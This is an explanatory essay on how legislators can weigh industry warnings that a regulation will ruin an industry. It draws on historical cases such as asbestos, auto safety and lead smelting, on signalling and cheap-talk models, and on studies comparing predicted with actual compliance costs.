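# Industry claims that regulation will destroy an industry: their record and how to weigh them

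## What it means to say that a rule will destroy an industry

Firms usually object to new government rules on what they may sell, how they may make it and what they may release into the air or water. Most objections are about money, paperwork or delay, but sometimes a firm or its trade association warns that a rule would end the industry or put most of its firms out of business. Such a warning is an existential claim, where "existential" refers to the industry, not humanity. US manufacturers have made existential claims about rules on car safety, exhaust and workplace exposure to asbestos, and some AI companies and investors have made them about proposed safety laws. Legislators and officials have to judge such claims before the rules apply, when nobody can yet observe the results.

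The ordinary complaint that a rule is costly is a different thing, though the two often turn up together. The Cry Wolf Project's *Costs will rise*, a page of statements by opponents of US regulation, has examples of both. The Western States Petroleum Association complained that a California workplace safety bill would bring "many unreasonable administrative burdens and costs". In March 1972 John Rainey, president of the American Asbestos Textile Corporation, objected to a proposed limit of two asbestos fibers per cubic centimeter of workplace air. The limit was "impossible to meet", Rainey said, and the expense "would definitely force us out of business". The oil companies could have been right about every burden and still have gone on refining oil. Rainey's prediction comes true only if the company closes. (The collection is useful for its wording and for little else: the Cry Wolf Project's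 *Quotes* introduces it as a chronicle of "false predictions and hyperbole", so it can't tell anyone how often such predictions fail.)

Compliance cost is what regulated firms spend, or give up in output and time, to meet a rule. OECD (2014) guidance for officials who estimate these costs also counts what the government spends on running and enforcing the rule, but that spending doesn't force firms to close. Compliance costs are large even where no industry is in danger. According to *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, an OECD working paper, regulation-related tasks took up 4.2 percent of US wages in 2024, up from 4.0 percent in 2012. The paper associates the increase with labor productivity about 0.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. So a firm can show that a rule is expensive, and even that it does some economic harm, without showing that anyone will go out of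 business. To support the claim that the rule will destroy an industry, the firm would also have to show how the rule would lead to closures.

### Five routes

One way a rule could destroy an industry is by requiring a level of performance that no known product or process reaches, so that firms must stop operating. Engineering evidence can support or undermine this claim, such as prototypes, suppliers' test results, or a plant in another country that already meets the limit. The claim holds only if no method will exist when the rule takes effect, which may be years after a firm makes the claim.

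A firm may instead say that it can comply, but not by the deadline. US carmakers did this in 1966, when they warned of plant closures over the first federal safety standards. To judge such a claim, one needs to know how long design, tooling and testing take, and whether some products on sale already comply. A later deadline would solve the problem, so even a sound claim of this kind is an argument only against the deadline and not against the rest of the rule.

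Another claim is that firms know how to comply but cannot afford to, because compliance would cost more than they earn. The size of the cost shows little without knowing the firms' profits and how much of the cost customers would bear. Firms can usually pass much of the increase on in prices when a rule raises every competitor's costs alike, but if it affects only some firms, the others can undercut them.

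A rule can also take away an input or a source of revenue, such as a raw material, a kind of data, or a class of customers. Complying may then cost almost nothing and still leave the firm with nothing to sell. Tobacco companies have made this kind of argument on behalf of shops. *Looking back and planning ahead*, a study of tobacco policy in New Zealand, describes the argument that retailers will go out of business as legal sales shrink and smugglers take over the trade. Checking it would mean finding out what share of the shops' income comes from tobacco and what else they could sell.

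Finally, production may move to places without the rule. Steve Lonegan, the New Jersey director of the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, blamed a regional carbon-trading program for adding to an "exodus of jobs and industry from our state", and opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, warned that AI developers would leave. A firm gains nothing by moving its factory across the border if the rule covers everything sold in a territory, including imports. Moving may be profitable if the rule covers only production inside the territory, provided that the plant, staff and customers can all move or can operate apart from one another.

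Speakers often give more than one reason that a rule will destroy an industry. Rainey gave two in two sentences, saying that nobody could meet the asbestos limit and that the cost of trying would be ruinous. It helps to ask which reason the speaker would still defend without the other, because an engineer can assess whether the limit can be met, while an accountant can assess the cost.

### From slogan to prediction

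A lawyer for the National Association of Retail Druggists once told a US Senate committee that a bill "could wreck the industry of pharmacy", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Bad for business*. *Do Corporations Cry Wolf?*, by the legal scholar Coleman, cites a similar warning from Ford's Lee Iacocca, who said in 1970 that the Clean Air Act "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Both industries survived, but neither statement was strictly false, because "could" is compatible with any outcome. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's parody of such forecasts: "I can confidently forecast that the Earth may be attacked by aliens tomorrow." Firmer-sounding phrases are not much better. The same article reports a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most respondents' readings of "a real possibility" ranged from about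 20 to about 80 percent.

*‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide to framing research questions, recommends Tetlock's "clairvoyance test". A question is precise enough if someone who could see the future could answer it definitively without first asking what the words mean. "Will this rule destroy the industry?" fails this test, but answering five further questions makes it precise enough.

To understand the claim, a reader needs to know which firms the speaker means, which provision would ruin them, and by what date they would close. An industry can contain a few very large firms and thousands of workshops, and a rule may ruin the workshops while barely affecting the large firms. The clauses of a long bill seldom all threaten an industry, and a legislator who knows which one is dangerous can change it and keep the rest. Rainey's statement is better than the druggists' on this point because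 it names the limit. Without a date, the speaker can always reply that the ruin is still to come.

The fourth question, compared with what, is harder because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. Analysts can only estimate it. In an example from the OECD guidance, 1,000 firms already file four reports a year at $200 each, and a new rule requires twelve. The twelve reports cost the firms $2.4 million a year in total, but they would have spent $800,000 without the rule, so the rule itself costs $1.6 million a year.

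The same mistake can be far larger with closures and lost output. US coal production fell 37 percent between 2008 and 2016, from 1,172 million tons to 739 million, according to *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Regulations, and Other Factors* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2017). In the journal version of the paper, Coglianese and colleagues attribute 92 percent of the decline to cheap natural gas and only 6 percent to environmental regulation. That 6 percent is about 26 million tons, or some 2 percent of 2008 production, so the decline would not support a 2008 prediction that new environmental rules would devastate coal mining.

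An ex ante estimate is a prediction of a rule's cost or effect made before the rule applies, and an ex post estimate is a measurement made afterwards. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) point out in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that the ex ante analyst has to imagine the world both with and without the rule, while the ex post analyst can observe the world with the rule but must still imagine the world without it. Ex post figures are therefore estimates too, and *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* warns against treating them simply as "actuals".

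Analysts are most likely to misjudge a rule's effects when they assume that everyone will carry on as before. Harrington and colleagues mention an estimate that a US limit of 0.5 parts per million for hexachlorobenzene, a toxic contaminant, would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Once the limit was official, farmers took steps to reduce its effect and had to destroy three cattle.

The last question is what observation would refute the claim. If the speaker can't name one, the claim is not yet a prediction.

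An invented case shows the whole procedure. A country has 400 potteries that make tableware, and its government proposes to limit, from January 1, 2028, how much lead may leach out of a glazed plate. The potters' association says that the rule will destroy the pottery industry. Inquiry shows that 280 of the potteries already use lead-free glazes and would have nothing to change. The other 120 would need hotter kilns, at $60,000 each. The association's claim already looks doubtful, because even if all 120 closed, 70 percent of the potteries would remain.

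The association falls back on a narrower claim, that the limit would wipe out the potteries that use lead glaze. Suppliers can deliver the kilns in time, so only the cost could close these potteries. A ten-year loan of $60,000 at 6 percent interest takes about $8,200 a year to repay. A pottery that earns $25,000 a year would lose a third of its profit, and one that earns $6,000 would probably close. The claim therefore depends on how many of the 120 potteries earn less than about $8,200 a year and could not raise their prices. Tax records might answer that before anyone votes.

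The claim also needs an estimate of how many potteries would close without the rule. Cheap imports have been closing about 5 percent of potteries a year, whether or not they use lead glaze, so about 12 of the 120 would close in two years anyway. The association's claim is now that if the leaching limit applies on January 1, 2028 as drafted, more than half of the 120 potteries that use lead glaze will have stopped making tableware by December 31, 2029, compared with about 12 without the rule. If 60 or more are still making tableware on that date, the association was wrong. If 70 have stopped, it was right about the number, and the next step is to check whether the 280 lead-free potteries also started closing faster, since that would point to imports rather than the rule.

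### The end of what?

The potters' association used "industry" to mean some of its members. Real claims shift in the same way between a product, a firm, a national industry and an activity worldwide. The closing of the last US smelter that made lead from ore shows how different these can be.

The Doe Run Company owned the smelter, which was in Herculaneum, Missouri. In 2008, after a lawsuit, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the national air standard for lead ten times stricter. Doe Run had planned to replace the smelter with a cleaner plant, but KBIA (2012), a Missouri radio station, reported that the company dropped the plan in 2012 as "an unacceptable financial risk". The smelter shut at the end of 2013. Doe Run told International Mining that it knew of no primary smelting process that would meet the air standard at Herculaneum. The shutdown was also a term of a legal settlement,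 and EPA's *Summary of Injunctive Relief Actions in Doe Run Settlement* (2010) lists it as "voluntary", although the company said it saw no alternative.

CBN's *Regulations Leave US Lead Industry Out in the Cold* has a headline about the whole lead industry, but only the smelting of lead from ore ended in the United States. The article says that the smelter had met 8 to 10 percent of US demand for lead and that recycled lead remained available. Buyers could also import lead from foreign smelters, which carried on. Doe Run went on mining lead, zinc and copper, and it still runs a refinery and a strip mill in Herculaneum, according to a state air-monitoring page, the Missouri Department of Natural Resources' *Herculaneum Dunklin High School Jefferson*. In 2008, it would have been accurate to predict that the rule would end primary lead smelting in the country, but not that it would end the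 lead industry. The difference might not have mattered to a worker at the smelter, but it should matter to a legislator, because losing the smelter calls for help for one town, while losing the industry might call for a different rule.

### When the rule changes first

Predictions about a rule's effects can be hard to test because the people who hear them can change the outcome. A softened rule is one that the authorities delayed, narrowed or relaxed after objections, so the original prediction was never fully tested.

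Harrington and colleagues describe how these disputes usually go. An agency proposes a rule, and the industry protests that it would cause widespread bankruptcies. The agency postpones the rule and perhaps makes it less strict. When the rule finally applies, firms comply for far less than they had predicted, and critics call the prediction a false alarm. But the firms had time to find cheaper methods during the delay, and if the agency had applied the rule at once, the cost would probably have been nearer the first estimate. Delay doesn't always lower the cost, though. US vehicle inspection programs started well after their 1992 deadline and still cost much more than forecast.

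Softening is common. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve rules, all of which agencies had changed during drafting to cut costs. Typical changes exempt a category of firms or a type of waste, or push back a date, and they can come days before publication, too late for anyone to revise the cost estimate. Some industries seek such changes. Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, reviewed 65 papers on tobacco companies' political activity and found that the companies tried to defeat measures outright and, failing that, to delay or weaken them. In Canada they delayed large health warnings on cigarette packs for 11 months. Repeal hides the effects of the original rule even more completely than softening does. New Zealand's government repealed its strictest anti-smoking measures before they took effect, so nobody will learn how many shops they would have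 closed.

An industry's costs can also be low because a rule is weakly enforced. After the US workplace safety agency limited coke oven emissions in 1976, the steel industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply.

In all these cases the prediction is untested, so it counts neither for the industry nor against it. Sometimes, though, one state or country applied the original version of the rule, or a few firms met the strict limit early. What happened to them is better evidence about the first prediction than anything that happened under the softened rule.

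## Why firms make the claim, and how much it counts as evidence

The potters' association in the invented example knew things its government did not, such as what each pottery earned and which kilns could run hotter. Real regulators are usually in the same position. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, point out that a firm can predict better than any official what its costs would be under a new standard and how long a new design would take to reach the production line. So an official who wants to know whether a rule would ruin an industry has to ask the firms in it, which have the most to gain from saying it would.

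### What a warning can gain

Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million a year. A two-year delay would save it $200 million, so a warning that raises the chance of that delay by one percentage point is worth $2 million, far more than the cost of writing a letter. The warning is therefore worth making even if the firms don't believe the rule is fatal or expect to defeat it.

Recent evidence suggests that objecting to proposed rules works. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 corporate governance rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed and finalized between 2007 and 2023. Using more than 6,600 public letters about these rules, the researchers traced changes in the final versions to the letters that the SEC cited when explaining them. Letters from public companies drew 69.4 percent more citations than letters from academics, and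 more changes in the direction the writers wanted, even after the researchers allowed for the letters' length and sophistication. They suspect that the SEC gives companies' letters more weight because companies can afford to sue. However, a letter may be only the visible part of a lobbying campaign, and few governance rules could ruin a company, so the study doesn't show that predicting ruin works.

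The study also found that over 96 percent of the companies' letters favored giving managers more discretion or less oversight. When the SEC cited a company's letter in making such a change, the company's shares did about 1.4 percentage points worse over three days than those of companies whose letters had no such success. Investors apparently thought that the managers had gained something at their expense. A chief executive who says that a rule would be a disaster for the company may therefore be partly defending his or her own interests.

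Firms can also be wrong in good faith. Until a rule is certain, a firm has little reason to pay engineers to look for a cheaper way of complying, and it may prefer not to know of one, because regulators might then require its use. Its cost estimate therefore covers only methods already available, and the search for cheaper ones starts once it has to comply. Harrington and colleagues attribute much of the overestimation they found in regulators' own forecasts to unanticipated innovations, and regulators lack the motive firms have to exaggerate. Deciding that a firm is sincere therefore doesn't settle whether its industry will survive.

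### When words alone carry information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true, and the listener can't verify it. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender who knows the facts sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when their interests are more closely aligned.

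A small example shows why the message has to be coarse. A firm needs between 0 and 40 months to comply with a rule, and the regulator considers every figure in that range equally likely. The regulator wants to grant exactly the time needed, while the firm wants four months more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the time it wants and the time granted. If the regulator believed exact figures, every firm would add four months to its true figure. The regulator would learn to subtract them, and the firms would add more.

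The firm can still usefully choose between two words, "short" and "long", with *x* months as the dividing line. The regulator answers "short" with the average of the lower range, *x*/2, and "long" with the average of the upper range, (*x* + 40)/2. A firm that needs exactly *x* months must be indifferent between the two answers, so the time it wants, *x* + 4, lies halfway between them. This gives *x* = 12. Firms that need less than 12 months say "short" and get 6, and the rest say "long" and get 26. If the firm wants *b* extra months instead of four, the dividing line is 20 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is ten, and every firm then says "long".

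A firm that opposes a rule outright is even less credible, because it wants as much delay as it can get, whatever its costs are. The regulator learns nothing from its prediction of ruin unless, for some reason, firms make such predictions less often when they are false.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much less often it would have to be. The probability of ruin given a warning is

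P(ruin | warning) = P(warning | ruin) × P(ruin) ÷ P(warning).

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 proposed rules, or 5 percent, really would destroy an industry. Firms warn of ruin in 95 percent of those cases, giving 95 true warnings. They also warn of ruin in 60 percent of the other 1,900 cases, giving 1,140 false ones. Of the 1,235 warnings, about 8 percent are true. If firms gave false warnings in only 10 percent of the 1,900 cases, there would be 190 false warnings and still 95 true ones, so about 33 percent of warnings would be true.

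All these inputs are illustrative. Raising the rate of true warnings from 95 to 100 percent barely changes the 8 percent. The rate of false warnings matters much more, and it is the one a listener can investigate, by finding out how often the same industry has predicted ruin before and survived. Silence is also evidence that a rule is not ruinous. With false warnings at 60 percent, firms say nothing about 765 of the rules, and only 5 of those, less than 1 percent, are ruinous.

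Even at 8 percent, the probability of ruin is higher than the 5 percent estimated before the warning. Most legislators would pay for an engineering study before taking that risk with a whole industry.

### Making honesty pay

In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel showed that whether firms gain by overstating or understating their costs depends on how the regulator will use the estimate. If the regulator plans to charge a fee for each ton of pollution, firms gain by understating the cost of cleaning up, because the regulator will then expect a low fee to be enough. Firms gain by overstating the cost when the regulator plans to issue tradable permits, since a higher estimate leads the regulator to issue more of them.

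Kwerel combined the two instruments so that neither lie pays. Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, sets out the algebra. Let P(*x*) be what it would cost firms to eliminate one more ton when they are emitting *x* tons, and let D′(*x*) be the damage that one more ton does. The best level of pollution is where the two are equal. The regulator knows D′ but has to ask firms for P, and they report P̂, which may be false. The regulator then issues *l* permits and promises to buy back any unused permit at a price *s*, having told the firms in advance that it will choose both numbers so that

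*s* = P̂(*l*) = D′(*l*).

If firms overstate their costs, the regulator issues too many permits, but it also sets a high buyback price, and nobody will sell a permit for less than the regulator pays. If firms understate their costs, permits are scarce and the market price rises. Either way, the price is the larger of P(*l*) and D′(*l*), and it is lowest when firms report their costs truthfully.

For instance, let P(*x*) = 100 − *x* and D′(*x*) = *x*, with *x* in thousands of tons and prices in dollars per ton. The best level of pollution is 50,000 tons. The table shows what a ton of pollution would cost the firms after each report.

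| What firms report | Fee alone | Permits alone | Kwerel's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low: 80 − *x* | $40 | $60 | $60 |
| The truth: 100 − *x* | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Too high: 120 − *x* | $60 | $40 | $60 |

But Montero proves that the scheme fails if the regulator gives the permits away. In the example, honest firms would receive 50,000 free permits and spend $1.25 million on cleaning up. Firms that reported 120 − *x* would receive 60,000 permits, spend $1.8 million on cutting emissions to 40,000 tons, and sell the 20,000 spare permits back for $1.2 million. Lying would cut their net cost to $600,000, and a bigger lie would earn them a profit. *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980) adds that the scheme needs a competitive permit market, and that honesty is a firm's best choice only if it expects the others to be honest. The paper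 also describes a tax that makes honesty the best choice whatever other firms do, by charging each firm for the damage from pollution plus the costs of all the other firms.

Most rules that firms say will destroy their industry, such as a crash standard or a limit on workplace dust, don't involve permits that a regulator can buy back. Kwerel's result is still useful in judging such a claim, because it gives a reason to ask how the firm expects its listener to use the figure. The firm may also have described the rule to someone else when it had the opposite incentive.

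### What the firm tells its investors

What a company tells regulators can be compared with what it tells investors. A public company in the United States has to describe its main risks in an annual report to the SEC, usually on Form 10-K. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Two Audiences, Two Stories* (2015) says that deceiving regulators carries no penalty, while misleading investors can make a company liable under the SEC's anti-fraud rule.

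In the year that Iacocca warned that the Clean Air Act could stop car production, he and Henry Ford II told shareholders in Ford's annual report, "We have no doubt that our industry will continue to grow". Coleman (2017), in *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk*, looked for the same pattern in companies' responses to a US requirement that oil companies blend renewable fuels such as ethanol into what they sell. Between 2010 and 2013, 36 public companies sent EPA comments on the yearly targets, and Coleman paired each comment with the company's next annual report, which made 56 pairs. The 16 companies that opposed the requirement, most of them oil companies, named more than three times as many harms to themselves in their comments as in their reports. Thirteen of the 16 named more harms in their comments than in their reports. Shell warned EPA of "severe economic harm" but told investors only that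 the policy would help biofuels, of which it was a large producer.

The annual report format alone doesn't explain the difference in detail, because the companies that stood to gain from the requirement named slightly more effects in their annual reports than in their comments.

A mismatch still doesn't show which statement is wrong. As Coleman wrote on the University of Calgary law blog ABlawg (2015), firms may want to reassure their investors, so the annual report could be the misleading statement. Both statements can also be sincere. Iacocca may have thought that the Act as written would stop production, but that Ford's warnings would get it changed.

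Sometimes a company tells lawmakers and investors different things because the two statements are about different subjects. In 2011 the chairman of DTE Energy, a Michigan electricity company, told Congress that the industry faced "a potential regulatory train wreck", while DTE's quarterly report said that it could not yet quantify the financial impact. A DTE vice president told the Associated Press, in *Companies sending multiple messages on EPA regulations*, that the testimony was about customers' bills and the report was about the company's finances. That explanation is reasonable for a company that predicted higher bills, but it would not work for one that predicted its own closure, because investors would want to know about that.

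*Puffery or Promises* (Wong 2017), a reply to Coleman by an SEC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, gives further reasons for caution. Annual reports don't have to quantify a proposed rule's effect, and counting gloomy statements can't prove that any one of them is false. Many firms also leave the gloomiest statements to trade associations, which don't usually file reports for investors. But Wong agrees that a regulator doesn't have to prove fraud before giving a comment less weight.

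A specific warning in a company's annual report counts for more than a general one, because lawyers fill these reports with general warnings. *Measuring Regulatory Barriers Using Annual Reports of Firms* (2023) notes that companies are quick to add a risk, for fear of lawsuits, and rarely remove one. A line saying that new rules "may adversely affect our business" is therefore weak support for a claim of ruin. It is harder to explain why a company that predicts ruin would leave such a line out.

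Extending the earlier count shows how useful this check might be. Suppose that companies facing real ruin tell investors so in their annual reports 80 percent of the time, and that companies giving false warnings repeat them there 10 percent of the time. Then 76 of the 95 true warnings would appear in annual reports, along with 114 of the 1,140 false ones. A warning that appears in both places would be right 40 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for one given only to the regulator. Coleman suggests that regulators ask firms to attach the relevant passages of their annual reports to their comments. Start-ups and other private companies have no such reports, so regulators would need a different check for them.

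### Firms that are not objecting

A rule that hurts an industry as a whole may still benefit some of its firms. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs enough. They give the example of a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. Suppose a product sells for $100, and a new standard adds $3 per unit to a large firm's costs and $15 per unit to its small competitors' costs. If the small firms cut back and the price rises to $108, the large firm makes $5 more on every unit. In general, a group of firms gains when the price rises by more than the group's average cost does, as Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) show in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*. They add that such a rule may also benefit consumers,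 so a firm's selfish reasons for supporting it do not prove that the rule is bad.

This is why it helps to ask the firms that have kept quiet. The 280 lead-free potteries would spend nothing on the new limit and might sell more plates if their competitors closed, so they would have good reason to tell the government that lead-free glazes work. Honda's low-emission engine provided similar evidence in the dispute over US exhaust standards. DuPont held patents on possible substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, and may have seen the CFC phaseout as a chance to gain market share.

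Claims by firms that support a regulation should also be discounted. A firm that hopes the regulation will eliminate its competitors will say that compliance is easy for everyone, even though it has shown only that it can comply itself. Firms that speak against their own interest provide better evidence. If the lead-free potteries, which would gain from the limit, agreed that most of the other 120 could not survive it, the government should take the warning much more seriously than when it came from the 120 alone.

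Agreement across an industry is weaker evidence when every firm stands to lose from the regulation. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson describe a "collective silence", in which all firms benefit as long as none tells the regulator what is feasible. A firm with low costs may be tempted to talk, but the others can retaliate, so Coglianese and colleagues advise officials to approach such firms informally and out of public view. Doing so reduces transparency and creates some risk that officials come to favor the firms that help them.

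### Asking for the accounts

The most direct check is to ask for the documents behind the claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Audited accounts, suppliers' quotations and test records are much closer to verifiable disclosure than a letter is. The most useful documents show the firm's profit on each product or, for a claim about time, how long its last redesign took.

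A firm that is close to ruin has a strong reason to open its books, so a refusal counts against the claim. The refusal is not conclusive, because the firm may be protecting trade secrets or may fear that a regulator who learns what it can do will later demand more of it.

Industry's defenders reasonably answer this suspicion by pointing out that firms are often the only source of real cost data. Regulators who try to manage without firms' help can waste a great deal of effort. When David Kessler ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. According to Coglianese and colleagues, the results were useless, and Kessler learned much more from sources inside the industry. To compel firms to hand over information, agencies need authority from Congress, which the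 FDA lacked in that case, and they have to know what to ask for. A determined firm can also delay a demand for a long time by fighting it in court.

An official who ignored every warning would lose this information and miss the occasional rule that is unworkable. But officials can use a firm's figures, such as the potters' $60,000 for a hotter kiln, without accepting its conclusion.

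## How accurate earlier cost predictions were

How far to discount a prediction of ruin depends on how often such predictions have been false. Economists have mostly studied whether estimates of a rule's cost made before it took effect matched those made afterward, which is easier to measure. Most of their studies test estimates by government agencies rather than by the industries that objected. An estimate can also be badly wrong even when no firm's survival was at stake.

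### What industries predicted

In 1980 the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of firms' spending on pollution control equipment under five US rules with the spending firms reported from 1974 to 1977. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reports that industry's forecasts were too high in four of the five cases and EPA's in three. Harrington and colleagues report that EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 percent below reported spending to 156 percent above it, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. These percentages are rough because the spending figures covered all of each industry's pollution control, not just the equipment required by the particular rules.

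*Falling Prices* (Hodges, 1997) compared early and later cost estimates for twelve environmental and workplace rules. The early estimate was higher in all twelve cases, and more than twice as high in eleven. Eban Goodstein and Hodges described the cases in *The American Prospect* the same year. Carmakers said in 1993 that limits on CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car, and by 1997 the estimate was $40 to $400. Before a 1977 law required mining companies to restore strip-mined land, estimates of the cost ranged from $6 to $12 per ton of coal. Eastern mines ended up paying 50 cents to $1 per ton.

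Several of the early figures came from the government's own consultants, which weakens the twelve-out-of-twelve result as evidence against industry. Harrington and colleagues also object that some of the comparisons set one forecast against a later forecast rather than against measured costs. In the strip-mining case, Goodstein and Hodges explain that production moved to flatter land, where restoration was cheap, and to underground mines. The cost per ton is therefore low partly because it is an average over the mines that were still worth operating, and it would have been just as low if every mine on a steep slope had closed.

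Other comparisons had similar results. A 2002 Stockholm Environment Institute study, described by Simpson, found that industries' estimates during negotiations over rules were consistently higher than the eventual costs. Another 2002 study, on fuel and vehicle rules, found that EPA usually overestimated price increases but was more accurate than industry. This evidence suggests that industries tend to overestimate costs, and by more than agencies do. The samples are too small and too mixed to show by how much.

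### What agencies predicted

There is more evidence on agency estimates. Harrington and colleagues found 25 rules that had both an agency's cost estimate and a detailed later study. They called an estimate accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's range or within 25 percent of its single figure. The Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* applied the 25 percent margin to 47 US rules, 40 of which had costs to compare. Simpson summarizes two European studies from 2006, one by MacLeod and colleagues on British rules and one by Oosterhuis and colleagues on EU environmental laws.

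| Study | Rules compared | Estimate too high | Too low | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 19 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Harrington and colleagues, cost per unit | 25 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, UK | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, EU | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Harrington and colleagues could not classify the total cost of the other six rules. People often quote their result as 12 overestimates and 6 underestimates of total cost because the abstract of the 1999 working paper gives those numbers, but 6 is the number of underestimates of cost per unit. In the 2000 journal version, which covers 28 rules, Harrington and colleagues report 14 overestimates and 3 underestimates of total cost.

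Cost per unit is, for example, the cost of removing a ton of pollution or refitting one plant. It matters more than total cost to a firm that fears closure. Suppose the government in the pottery example had expected 240 potteries to need a $60,000 kiln, for a total of $14.4 million, but only 120 needed one. Its estimate would be twice the true total, yet a pottery that earned $6,000 a year still could not pay for its kiln.

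In the US sample, EPA overestimated unit costs for three rules, underestimated them for four and got four about right. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, overestimated them for three, underestimated them for two and got three about right. This record gives no general reason to mark down a per-plant figure from either agency. State and foreign agencies did worse, overestimating unit costs in six cases out of seven. EPA and OSHA did tend to overestimate total costs, because they expected their rules to reduce pollution or exposure more than they did.

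The Office of Management and Budget's count leans toward overestimates only because of one study of household appliances, which supplied four of the 16 overestimates. Without that study's six cases, the count would be 12 estimates too high, 12 too low and 10 about right. The office calls its 47 rules a convenience sample, and they are less than a tenth of the major rules issued in the period. Fifteen of them also appear in the journal article by Harrington and colleagues, so neither study independently confirms the other.

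The Dutch record is better. Simpson reports that the Netherlands overestimated the costs of five of eight environmental measures, but only one estimate was as much as double the later figure. The estimates came to just over €12 billion in total, which was 13 percent too high. Oosterhuis and colleagues credit the country's good statistics for this accuracy.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. Only a few of the studies gave evidence on a rule's total cost, so the review looks mainly at how firms complied. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than EPA had expected. This matters for any claim that firms can't comply, because such claims usually assume a particular method of compliance.

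### Why the estimates were wrong

The most common explanation is technical change, and one good example is HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs. In 1986, when analysts estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, nobody had a commercial process for making it. Harrington and colleagues cite a finding that most new American cars had HFC-134a in their air conditioners from 1991 on.

Agencies have a legal reason to leave future inventions out of their cost forecasts. Many US pollution laws require an agency to identify a technology that can already meet the limit, and the agency then estimates its cost. Firms are free to use anything cheaper, so the estimate is closer to a maximum than to a best guess. Some EPA staff deliberately aimed for an upper bound to avoid embarrassment or trouble in court. Firms also point out when an agency's estimate is too low, but have little reason to do so when it is too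 high.

Other overestimates occur because the analyst misjudged the baseline, which is what would happen without the regulation. If a factory is already cleaner than the agency believes, it needs to do less to comply and spends less than predicted, even if the agency forecast the price of the equipment correctly.

Weak compliance and softened rules also make forecasts look too high. In four of the 12 cases in which Harrington and colleagues found total cost overestimated, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had assumed. One was EPA's 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb. EPA predicted that peanut farmers would lose about $70 million in the first year, but then let them use another weedkiller, paraquat, under emergency exemptions. A later study found that the farmers saved about $400,000 a year. That saving is not evidence of what the ban would have cost without the exemptions.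 The Office of Management and Budget also doubts the saving itself, because nobody had estimated how much of the crop farmers lost by using a less effective product.

The two studies also disagree about the 1976 coke oven limit, which many steel plants did not fully meet. Harrington and colleagues classify its total cost as overestimated and its unit cost as underestimated. The Office of Management and Budget classifies its cost as underestimated, because the required engineering controls proved infeasible and full compliance would have cost more than the agency said. The second reading is better for judging a prediction that the rule would ruin the industry, since that prediction was about what would happen if firms had to comply.

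### Could honest forecasts look like this?

Advocates of regulation often draw a bolder conclusion from this record. *For EPA Regulations, Cost Predictions Are Overstated*, from the environmental research group WRI, states that environmental rules "end up costing far less than both industry and the EPA predict". Simpson, an EPA economist, argues that the evidence doesn't establish that regulators' estimates are biased.

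In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs on average from the true value. Ten rules might look identical in advance, but nine will cost $80 million each and the tenth will cost $280 million for reasons nobody can foresee. The average is $100 million, so an unbiased analyst would predict $100 million for every rule and be too high nine times out of ten.

Simpson gives reasons to expect costs to be skewed this way. Analysts often calculate total cost by multiplying the cost per unit by the number of units. Even if each is as likely to be above its average as below it, their product is not. For instance, if both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25 but is below that about 60 percent of the time. Innovation may have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap method but occasionally fail at great expense.

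Another common piece of evidence is that the ratio of predicted to actual cost averages more than one. Simpson shows that this too can happen without bias. Suppose a rule will cost either $50 million or $150 million, with equal probability, and the analyst correctly predicts the average, $100 million. The ratio will be either 2 or 2/3, which averages 1.33. The general result is Jensen's inequality. For an uncertain positive cost *C* with average E[*C*],

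E[*C*] × E[1/*C*] ≥ 1,

because 1/*C* rises faster when *C* falls than it drops when *C* rises by the same amount. A few rules that turn out to be nearly free can therefore raise the average ratio enormously.

Simpson proposes a different test, which fits a straight line to pairs of estimates:

ex post cost = *α* + *β* × ex ante cost + error.

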